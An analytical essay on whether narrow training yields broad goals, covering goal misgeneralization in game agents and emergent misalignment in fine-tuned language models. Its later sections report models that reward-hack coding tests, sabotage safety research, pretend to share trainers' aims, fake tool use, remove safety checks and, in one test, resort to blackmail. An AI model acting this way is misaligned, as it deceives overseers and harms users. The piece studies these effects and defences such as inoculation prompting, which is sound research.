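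Pope sees more regularity in these cases. He thinks someone who grew up loving dogs will probably not want a future without them, even after gaining more power. Barnett and colleagues argue that a child raised in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too. With people, they write, "You do get what you train for." But the medieval Church condemned interest for centuries, and merchants who belonged to it hid interest in the exchange rates on their bills of exchange. Their upbringing may have predicted what they said about lending better than what they did.

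Pope also denies that modern life shows what happens when a trained system meets new conditions. He argues that ancestral and modern humans are two "training runs", because each person learns afresh from the world they are born into. Someone who grew up with ice cream learned to like it in the modern world. This is a fair point about learned tastes, but the taste receptors and the pleasure attached to them come from the genome, which selection shaped in ancestral conditions. People also meet new conditions within a single lifetime. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, and many of the women who first took it had grown up without expecting anything like it.

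Some defenders of the analogy claim only that a training signal does not determine the goal that results, and they use evolution as a memorable example. They do not argue that AIs will be misaligned with their training because humans are misaligned with evolution. Simplicia agrees with the limited claim in the dialogue, calling the idea that a system will simply want its reward "really dumb". She and Doomimir disagree about whether people can learn enough about training to predict what it will produce. The defenders' claim is the weak conclusion again, and it leaves open how broad the resulting goals will be.

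### The argument after the 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* brought the comparison between evolution and training to a large audience in September 2025, and much of the criticism concerned its fourth chapter, on whether you get what you train for. One LessWrong reader asked why the book did not answer a point by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano thinks natural selection is a weak analogy because people can deliberately shape training. If someone bred humans for friendliness and obedience, he would expect them to stay friendly across the present range of human behaviour, though the process might break down far beyond it.

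A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave an answer that he thought mostly represented the institute's position, though neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had seen it. Tigers are bright orange because their prey cannot easily distinguish orange from green, so selection for concealment left them conspicuous to humans. He argued that, similarly, developers can select an AI only for what they test, and everything else about it may change freely. He thinks this problem is worse for AI than for dogs, because a breeder starts with an animal whose nature is largely fixed.

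The critic replied that a network's untested qualities can't take just any form. Neural networks seem to favour simple functions that fit their data, so the important question is what the simplest function would do in new situations. The staff member agreed that this tendency exists but didn't think it was strong enough to remove the danger. The tiger is a weaker example of breadth than it first appears, because its fur had to have some colour and selection only left open which one. As with the hens' aggression, the surprise was in something the animal already had. A chess network's style of play could easily surprise its developers in this way, but the network has no attitude to people or money that could drift unnoticed.

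Other reviewers wanted the book to rely less on theory and more on existing AI systems. Clara Collier's review in the magazine *Asterisk*, *More Was Possible*, says little about evolution but criticises the book's use of evidence. Yudkowsky had already concluded in 2006 that AIs would have alien values, when he expected people to write AIs by hand. The book now supports this conclusion partly by arguing that developers "grow" AIs instead of crafting them. Collier thinks that growing them may count against the conclusion, because the most advanced systems learn from human text. She adds that when chatbots have acted against people's interests, their motives have been easy enough to understand, as with flattery, which keeps users coming back.

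Collier also thinks the book depends on AI leaping suddenly from weaker than humans to far stronger, since otherwise people could learn from the systems in between. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments do not depend on such a leap, but Collier was not persuaded. If AI improves gradually, the analogy with evolution is less necessary, because tests on each system are a better guide to the next one than the history of our species is.

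Barnett and colleagues, whose company Mechanize works on automating jobs, made the same demand in November 2025. They complain that the chapter on misaligned goals contains almost no research on real AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares list some examples online, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail in a test, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots that encouraged delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is what one would expect if AIs had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues object that blackmail, antisemitism and flattery are all human behaviour, and that the incidents were rare.

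The book argues that when most chatbots say they are friendly, this is poor evidence about their motives, because developers trained them over and over until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office, who might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone. But we already know a good deal about our coworkers' motives, because they have brains and childhoods like ours. Still, Barnett and colleagues are right that a theory that fits both friendly and unfriendly behaviour has not yet told us what to expect.

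One reader of their essay defended arguing without experiments, on the grounds that some dangers may appear only in systems much more capable than today's. That may be true of superintelligence, but it is a much weaker justification for untested claims about narrow training, because researchers have already trained many systems on a single objective and can test what those systems pursue.

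## Game-playing agents trained on one reward

Experiments on game-playing agents can show fairly directly what a system comes to pursue. The network starts with random internal numbers, so it has no earlier goals, and it learns from one reward in levels that the researchers design. After training, the researchers can change the levels and watch where the agent goes.

Most of the experiments below are early results, from 2019 to 2023, on small networks with a few million parameters, roughly a hundred-thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. They are useful here because they distinguish the range of an agent's skills from the range of its goals. That distinction matters because the strong conclusion is about goals, and an agent can learn many skills in pursuit of one goal.

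### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and wins by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The obstacles varied between levels, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

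The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still handled the enemies and obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had always earned the same reward in training, and the agents learned to reach the end, which seems to be easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its trainers did not intend. In a failure of skill, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck. CoinRun is a working example of the problem that Hubinger and colleagues described with an imaginary maze with red doors.

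The agents were not completely indifferent to the coin. An agent that runs to the right will touch some coins by accident, so the researchers worked out how often it would miss an invisible one. The trained agents missed the visible coin less often. A later paper on the same problem, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent still got the moved coin 55.5% of the time. That figure includes coins that happened to be in the agent's way, so it is weak evidence of how strongly the coin attracted it.

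Going right and going to the end wall also earn the same reward in training. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and in all 114 cases the agent went through it and kept moving right. The network had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. So one reward had produced two different proxies for the coin in the same network, moving right for the actor and reaching the end wall for the critic.

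In another of their games, the agent collected keys and used each one to open a chest. It earned a reward only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test levels, there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its inventory, a display in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had. The researchers compare goals like this key collecting to the human appetite for rich food.

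### Cheese or corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agents later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers trained fifteen networks, varying the size of the region in that corner where the cheese could appear. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied the internals of the network trained with cheese in the 5-by-5 region.

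The researchers first collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at some square, and recorded which way the agent went. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them and usually went towards the corner in the others. A statistical model using only three distances, such as the one between the cheese and the corner, predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Even after allowing for the length of the walk, the agent was more likely to pursue cheese that was closer in a straight line. Its choices were therefore not just random, though the model left many of them unexplained.

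The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. The researchers found eleven channels whose high values followed the cheese when they moved it. To test whether these channels affect what the agent does, they replaced the channels' values with values from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision point changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in different places. The eleven channels evidently influence the agent mainly by representing where the cheese is, although the 11% suggests that they carry other information too.

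The researchers could also steer the agent by changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage of the network, which often sent it to the matching part of the maze as if there were cheese there. This did not work for every location, and the agent sometimes ignored the imaginary cheese, as it sometimes did real cheese. Real cheese still attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking it that the researchers did not find.

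Mini and colleagues calculated how the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, differ between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference while the agent was playing made it much less likely to go to the cheese. They calculated a similar difference for the corner, and adding it made the agent more likely to go there. Doing both at once produced both effects, which suggests that the two attractions are at least partly separate. But adding the cheese difference did not make the cheese more attractive, and subtracting the corner difference did not make the corner less attractive, so the two differences are not simple controls for two desires.

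This is the clearest case here of a single reward producing more than one goal. The agent pursued either the cheese or the corner depending on the maze, much as hunger and fear drive a person in different circumstances. Both goals are places in a maze, however, so they are much less varied than human motives.

### How much variety corrects the goal

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agents went after it far more reliably in the test, and more random levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to find them anywhere. In the cheese maze, the agents' attraction to the corner was harder to remove, and it weakened only gradually as the researchers enlarged the region where the cheese could appear.

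In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 in any level, and the cheese is away from the corner in a share α of the levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most α on average. If α is 0.01, its average is within 0.01 of the best possible, and training that stops that close may never correct it.

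They tested this in three small grid games with the same kind of mouse. They kept each game's reward fixed and varied only the share of training levels in which the proxy and the true goal called for different behavior, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In two of the games, agents trained in the ordinary way kept the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the agent could mistake the dish for the goal, 1% was enough to correct the error. The 2% in CoinRun was therefore not a general threshold.

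Their remedy depends on *regret*, the difference between the agent's score in a level and the highest possible score. A program searches for levels with high regret and trains the agent on them more often, so an agent that ignores the cheese soon meets many levels in which that is a mistake. With this method, agents in the cheese-in-the-corner game learned the right goal when only 1% of the original levels called for different behaviour from the proxy. The best version worked in all three games at every nonzero share of such levels they tried, but it needed an exact calculation of the highest possible score. A version that estimated this score from the agent's past results did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. All versions also need a reward that is correct in the rare levels, and some way of finding or creating those levels.

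The experiments on variety show that a developer can correct an agent's goal without changing the reward. Natural selection never searched for situations in which our ancestors' drives would fail, whereas Muir in effect did this for his hens by testing them in crowded cages. Variety made the agents' goals more accurate but gave no sign of making them broader, and an agent that has seen coins in many places pursues coins more strictly, if anything.

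### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) produced a much wider range of behaviour from a single kind of reward. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes a simulated physical world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps, in which one to three hiders played against one to three seekers. The hiders received 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, so the hiders had time to prepare. Apart from a penalty for straying too far, the agents had no other reward, not even for touching the objects.

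The agents learned by playing against one another, and their strategies changed in six stages.

| Stage | What the agents learned | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls of the shelters | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | About 110 million |
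| 5 | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock every box before they build | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Agents could ride on a box only because, in this world, they can push themselves along without touching the ground, and a box they are holding moves with them. In a separate measurement, their standard network needed 132 million games to reach the fourth stage. Those games contained 31.7 billion time steps, about 160 times as much experience as the CoinRun agents had.

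There were so many stages because the teams were competing. Each time one team found a better strategy, the other faced a new problem, so the demands kept changing under a fixed reward, as they did for our ancestors. The agents also cooperated. Teams of three hiders locked 36% more boxes in the preparation time than a hider working alone, and they often carried separate boxes to the same building site. This cooperation resembles social behaviour, but it is not evidence that the agents liked company, because the team shared its reward.

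The variety of the world also mattered. When Baker and colleagues kept the reward the same but removed the randomly placed walls, they saw only four stages. When they also reduced each team to one agent, they saw only two. Yet with the random walls in place, one agent on each side and seven boxes of fixed shapes were enough to produce all six stages. Some kinds of variety mattered far more than others, as with the bacteria that kept the ability to use a second sugar only where they needed it.

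*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which agents met one new set of tasks after another. Training on slightly varied tasks helped them learn later ones, but training on very varied tasks made them worse at learning later ones. This result, too, is about skill, and it does not show what the agents would pursue if their goals differed from their tasks.

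### Many skills and perhaps one goal

Baker and colleagues tested how general the hide-and-seek agents' skills were by retraining them on five new tasks in the same kind of world. They compared them with networks that started from random weights and with networks trained only to seek unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents learned faster and ended with higher scores on three tasks: finding a box, locking it and returning to the starting point; locking four boxes in an order they had to discover; and placing boxes on marked spots.

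The hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than the novelty-seeking networks at counting boxes that had moved out of sight. The fifth task was to build a shelter around an object. Although the agents had practiced building shelters over millions of games, they reached the same score as networks trained from scratch, and took slightly longer. On the building tasks, agents from the first stage of hide-and-seek, which had never used a tool, did about as well as agents from the last stage. The researchers suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with hide-and-seek to be reused easily in retraining.

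So the hide-and-seek agents did gain a range of skills, but a narrower one than the list of stages suggests. The five tasks do not measure whether the agents also gained a range of goals. In each task the agents received a new reward and more training, so the results show what they could learn to do, not what they were trying to do before. In hide-and-seek, an agent that had come to enjoy building shelters would look the same as one that built them only to hide.

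One way to tell these apart would be to put trained hiders in a world without seekers and see whether they still built shelters. If they did, they might value shelters for their own sake, as the agent with the keys seemed to value keys, or they might be following a fixed habit. Such a result would not be surprising. Because shelters are part of the game, it would add a proxy without extending the agents' interests beyond the objects in their world.

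Agents can also acquire another goal in a more ordinary way, by being rewarded for it. In a variant of the game, Baker and colleagues added food that rewarded the hiders if they ate it while out of sight, and the hiders began building their shelters around the food. In a version where the food kept disappearing and reappearing elsewhere in a large area, it was too hard to protect, so the hiders ignored it and built a small shelter for themselves.

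The experiments differ in so many ways that comparing them directly is risky. CoinRun's agents played alone, in levels where the coin was always at the end, and learned the wrong goal. The hide-and-seek agents faced opponents that kept changing and learned many skills, but nobody tested their goals closely enough to know whether they were the right ones. The experiments give no evidence that competition protects agents from learning the wrong goal, or that wrong goals come with a broad range of skills.

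### What the tests could have detected

None of these experiments showed a motive that reached beyond the game. The agent that tried to collect the keys in its inventory display came closest, but it was still pursuing keys. These results would be stronger evidence against wider motives if the tests had been able to detect them.

The agents could only go to places in a game, and the researchers mostly compared two or three places that they had chosen in advance. Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test of whether an agent has a goal, which has the same limitation. Let *R* stand for a possible goal, *w*(*R*) for how plausible it is before anyone observes the agent, and *p*(path | *R*) for the probability that an agent with that goal would take the path that the researchers saw. The probability of the path, if the agent is pursuing something, is

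Σ *w*(*R*) × *p*(path | *R*)

where the sum runs over all the goals on the list. If this is greater than the probability of the path for a system that only follows fixed rules, the test classes the system as an agent with a goal. It worked on simple paths that the researchers generated in a grid. Paths to the place where the goal used to be counted as goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999, and paths of random wandering with a probability of only 0.07. But the goals on the list were all squares in the grid. A system that wanted anything else would have appeared to want a square or to have no goal.

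Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used a much broader measure. They trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained 96 of them again with a different rewarded object. Afterwards they tested every agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects that included a colour and two shapes never seen in training. Over 100 mazes for each pair, they counted how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

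The agents' preferences were surprisingly consistent. If each object has a score, the probability that an agent chooses object A over object B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so a difference of 1 in the scores means that it chooses A about 73% of the time. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and predicted the choices in the others. They got the preferred object right in about 90% of cases, leaving out near-ties, although nothing in training had rewarded consistency between objects the agents had never had to choose between. Shape generally mattered more than colour.

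What an agent learned to pursue in the first stage still influenced it after the second, even when the new reward was unrelated. This is a small parallel to Rayo and Robson's idea that a harmless older drive can survive. Agents trained on objects with a wider range of features also went on to pursue more kinds of object. This is the best evidence among the game experiments that a varied history can broaden an agent's goals, though the researchers trained each agent only once, used one kind of network, and changed the reward as well as the history. The extra objects also resembled ones that had earned a reward.

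Even this measure could detect only a preference for coloured shapes. An agent that can only move up, down, left and right cannot act on a wish for company or money, and like a network trained only on chess, it has no concept of either. The experiments were therefore almost certain to find no wider motive, so they are only weak evidence against the strong conclusion as a general claim.

We can learn more from these agents about equally confined systems, such as a chess program. A fair test of whether narrow training can bring out wider motives needs a network that already has concepts from outside its task and an opportunity to act on them, both of which language models provide.

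## Language models fine-tuned on one narrow task

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the Internet. In *fine-tuning*, they train it further on a smaller set of examples that teach a particular job or manner, such as answering questions politely.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change its answers on unrelated subjects. They called the effect *emergent misalignment*. In this research, a misaligned answer is roughly one that is hostile, deceptive or harmful to people.

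### Insecure code

Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code. Each answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the team asked the model about other things, it praised Nazis, lied in answer to factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice.

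The fine-tuned model gave such answers only some of the time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives the rate as 20% for eight questions picked afterwards because they had produced interesting behaviour, and 6% for 48 questions chosen in advance. The 6% figure is the better guide to the model's general behaviour.

The team also ran two controls. In one, GPT-4o was trained on secure code written for the same requests. In the other, the insecure answers stayed the same, but the users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither model became broadly misaligned. The teaching control is especially informative because only the implied motive changed. Giving a teacher the flawed example they requested is helpful, whereas slipping the same flaw into a trusting user's program is malicious or careless.

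In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects other than code, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Wrong answers in any one subject produced more misalignment than insecure code did, and correct answers produced none. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

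Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also cause misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on unpopular tastes in art, music and books, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the model then gave some misaligned answers. Fine-tuning on popular tastes did not have this effect.

Most of these tests score a model's written answers to questions. They show that the model's behaviour has changed broadly, but a model that recommends robbing a bank may not be pursuing any goal of its own.

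### Models that hardly show the effect

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 models with public parameters. They fine-tuned each public model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, and had it complete 240 sentences. One sentence began with someone betraying the speaker's trust. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it with the speaker ending the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it had the speaker hunt the person down with a gun.

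GPT-4o reproduced the original finding, but only two of the 12 public models became misaligned in both runs: DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion). Three others became misaligned in only one.

Model size cannot fully explain the weak results for insecure code, because other training data misalign much smaller models. Wang and colleagues describe work by Edward Turner and others, who trained models on narrow sets of bad advice and got misaligned answers 40% of the time from models with as few as 14 billion parameters. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that such data worked on three families of public models. The weak results for insecure code may therefore be due as much to the data as to the models.

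Training on ordinary human errors also had little effect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed functions from real software and on people's wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Misalignment appeared only in models that had also become incoherent, and it stayed below 1% when the researchers stopped training before that happened. The strong effects came mostly from synthetic data in which every answer was wrong.

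*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depends heavily on minor properties of the training data. Wang and colleagues had reduced a misaligned GPT-4o's rate of bad answers to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* at first showed a similarly quick recovery, but it came largely from a difference in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Such quick recoveries may therefore depend on details unrelated to good conduct.

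### Characters learned in pretraining

The leading explanation is that the narrow examples strengthen a character the model already learned to represent in pretraining, rather than teaching it to be hostile. Pretraining text contains the words of honest experts, cynics, criminals and villains, and a model has to represent what such people are like to predict their words well. Fine-tuning then strengthens whatever makes the examples more likely. If the examples are insecure code, that includes a careless or malicious character, who would write such code. Strengthening this character also affects the model's answers on other subjects, such as medicine, money and ruling the world.

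Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represented the model's activations as a combination of a few *features* from a list of 2.1 million. Each feature tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They picked the 1,000 features that became most active after fine-tuning on wrong answers, then tested each by strengthening or weakening it.

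Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. In ordinary text, the most powerful activates on the speech of morally questionable characters, and several others activate on sarcasm or deliberately bad advice. Strengthening the most powerful feature in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned without any fine-tuning, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made them behave better. The change in this feature also distinguished every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

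Further evidence comes from an experiment that used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, to give inaccurate answers. The model received a score for each answer, with higher scores for inaccurate ones, rather than examples of wrong answers to copy. It also became broadly misaligned, although a score carries far less information than a written answer and could hardly have taught it a whole character. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned taking on a role such as a "bad boy persona".

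Betley and other colleagues later showed that a model can adopt a character after training on harmless facts. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The questions for those 90 answers all included the same unusual formatting instruction. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment and included that instruction in their test questions, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of unrelated questions. None of the 90 answers contained Hitler's opinions, so the model must have got them from pretraining.

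In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning four public models on misaligned data strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Strengthening single features by hand raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. To find the features' likely sources, they searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text connected with them, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

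Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model acquires a general evil character, which would presumably show itself whatever the subject. They measured how far each of 822 questions lay from the fine-tuning examples in the original model's activations, and found that closer questions drew more evil answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. They averaged the questions in small groups and used the best-performing layer of each network, so the relation is probably weaker for single questions.

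Telling an ordinary model to be evil usually did not produce this pattern, but in one of the four models compared it produced almost the same one. Li and colleagues also found that the internal change behind misalignment differs between datasets. In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction of change found in a model trained on insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

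These results count against the idea that a single villainous persona takes over the whole model, but not against the claim that pretraining supplied the material, since Li and colleagues make their predictions from the model as it was before the narrow training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could also partly predict from a model's activations before fine-tuning how it would answer particular questions afterward.

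### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model could fit a set of bad medical advice by becoming harmful only when giving medical advice or by becoming harmful in general. Training seems to favour the general version. Anna Soligo and her colleagues compared the two in 2026, and *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* summarises their finding that the generally misaligned model had consistently lower error on the narrow examples. Training produced the general version by default, but they could produce the narrow one by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour.

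Zhang and colleagues changed the training schedule to try to keep what the model learned narrow. They found no strong case of a model that fitted the examples equally well and behaved better on other subjects.

Fine-tuning a model to give harmful medical answers can make it harmful on other subjects too. A likely reason is that confining the harm to medicine requires the model to learn an extra restriction, and training only on medical questions doesn't reward it for doing so. The agents in CoinRun kept running right for a similar reason, because no training level penalised it.

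But fine-tuned models do partly learn to limit the behaviour to settings like the one they were trained in. When Betley's team made its questions look more like programming tasks, the fine-tuned GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65%. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the model reduces its training error both by shifting its general behaviour and by learning to behave badly in settings that resemble its training.

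### Cheating on coding tests

Reinforcement learning on real tasks can produce a similar effect without anyone selecting bad answers on purpose. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score through a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program exit before the tests run. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in coding environments from the company's own model training. Models that learned to cheat there went on to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety research and pretend to share their trainers' aims.

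Further training on polite conversation removed the misalignment from ordinary chat, but when the models carried out tasks by themselves, up to 70% of it remained on some tests. The models took actions nobody had asked for, which comes closer to evidence about goals than answers to questions do. However, the researchers had given the models hints about the loopholes, so the experiment does not show how often models would find them unaided.

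In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B, Meta's public model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests that it could pass only by cheating. One of their later evaluations made the model a trading assistant that could expand its influence by framing a human colleague for misconduct. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, and did not rise in training runs where it never learned to.

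Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a milder result. They tested a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks. It gave no misaligned answers to their main set of questions, but it more often pretended to have used tools it lacked and more often removed safety checks.

### Pretraining in the place of a selection history

Of these cases, emergent misalignment comes closest to supporting the strong conclusion that training in a narrow domain may produce wide-ranging goals. The fine-tuning examples concern one subject, but the model's behavior changes on many others. However, this breadth was already present from pretraining, which applies a simple criterion, predicting the next word, in an extremely open domain that covers nearly everything people write about. Pretraining resembles natural selection in the ancestral environment in this respect, and it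 also produces varied dispositions. Fine-tuning then changes the relative strength of those dispositions.

This second step has parallels in biology. Humans inherited hunger and fear from much older animals, and selection for laying eggs probably made hens more violent only because chickens already pecked one another. In both cases, recent conditions acted on traits that had evolved much earlier. A network trained from scratch on only the 6,000 coding examples would lack the concepts needed to recommend robbing a bank, as would one trained only on chess. These experiments therefore provide very little evidence about systems that developers train narrowly from the beginning.

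The comparison with evolution is imperfect. Hunger and fear persisted because they helped the animals that had them. A language model can talk like a villain because people wrote about villains and the model was trained to predict their words. That ability may never have moved the model to do anything, and it usually doesn't show until a prompt or further training brings it out. Another difference is that fine-tuning seems to strengthen a general manner, such as malice or carelessness, that affects the model's responses on many subjects. This is less like the separate appetites that humans have.

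Jose and Stastny's work gives some idea of how firmly pretraining fixes these dispositions. They wrote about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way of finding faults in tests, and trained Llama-3.3-70B on them before teaching it to cheat. The documents led the model to speak well of reward hacking and defend that view in debate, but it still became misaligned when it learned to cheat, more so than a model that had never seen them. The documents came to some 200 million tokens (words or parts of words), while Meta had pretrained the model on about 15 trillion, some 75,000 times as many. The old association between cheating and bad character was therefore hard to displace, but new ones were easy to add. When the documents linked cheating to particular ethical opinions that the model did not already associate with it, the models that learned to cheat adopted those opinions.

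### What control of the data achieved

Natural selection had no way to mark some of our ancestors' successes as exceptions, but developers can do something close to this with one sentence. In a method they call *inoculation prompting*, Tan and colleagues added an instruction to every training example that openly called for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and removed it before testing. The models still learned to write insecure code but very rarely gave misaligned answers. The same sentence also worked for models trained on the odd artistic tastes.

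The method relies on the instruction explaining the example. If the model already predicts that an evil assistant will write flawed code, the example is unsurprising, and training on it is less likely to change the model's general character. A sentence that described a model writing code but did not mention the flaws had no effect. Tan and colleagues think the users' requests in Betley's teaching control also worked by explaining the flawed code.

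Anthropic has begun using inoculation in training Claude. In MacDiarmid's experiments, it reduced misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Jose and Stastny confirmed that it worked on their model. They also mention another replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit. Researchers have tried giving the explanation at an earlier stage of training instead. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), one version of this reduced misaligned answers outside the training subject from 41% to 17%.

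Mixing good examples with bad ones also reduces misalignment. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples and found mild misalignment when 75% of the code was insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was wrong. But the model's internal feature for morally questionable characters grew more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, before the tests detected any misalignment. Li and colleagues reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average by rewriting training sets in another format, for instance turning medical advice into code with the same content.

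Schreiber and Goldstein stopped training sooner. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task at the last point before misalignment became detectable. But the version of Qwen3-235B that stopped training early was about as easy to provoke with hostile prompts as the fully trained one.

Dubiński and colleagues found that several of these remedies partly hide the problem instead of removing it. They tested the models on ordinary questions, then on questions containing a cue from the training.

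| Training | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, of which 20% were poisoned fish dishes | A fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | Reply formatted as Python | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | Reply formatted as Python | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | Question presented as class material | Near 0% | 7.1% |

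The first three rows are for GPT-4o and the last is for GPT-4.1. The fishing figure comes from a single question, and GPT-4o showed almost no effect in the teaching case. In the third row, the chat examples left very little misalignment even with the cue. In the other rows, a developer who asked only ordinary questions would have passed a model that still misbehaved in certain settings.

Inoculation leaves cues that can bring back the suppressed behaviour, and some are hard to foresee. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona by training it with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. With no instruction, most of the models hardly ever claimed to be Hitler. With the training instruction they did so nearly every time, and an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in many cases. *Hidden-State Similarity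 Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that best revive a suppressed behaviour are those whose activations are closest to the inoculation instruction's. This may help developers find such prompts in advance.

Training a model on its own answers reduced the problem in some models, as did including written reasoning in the examples. When prompted with the inoculation instruction, a DeepSeek-V3.1 model trained to give false answers to trivia questions gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.1% after fine-tuning that included the reasoning. These checks are easier for researchers who planted the bad examples and know what they looked like than for a developer whose data contain bad examples by accident and who has to guess which setting to test.
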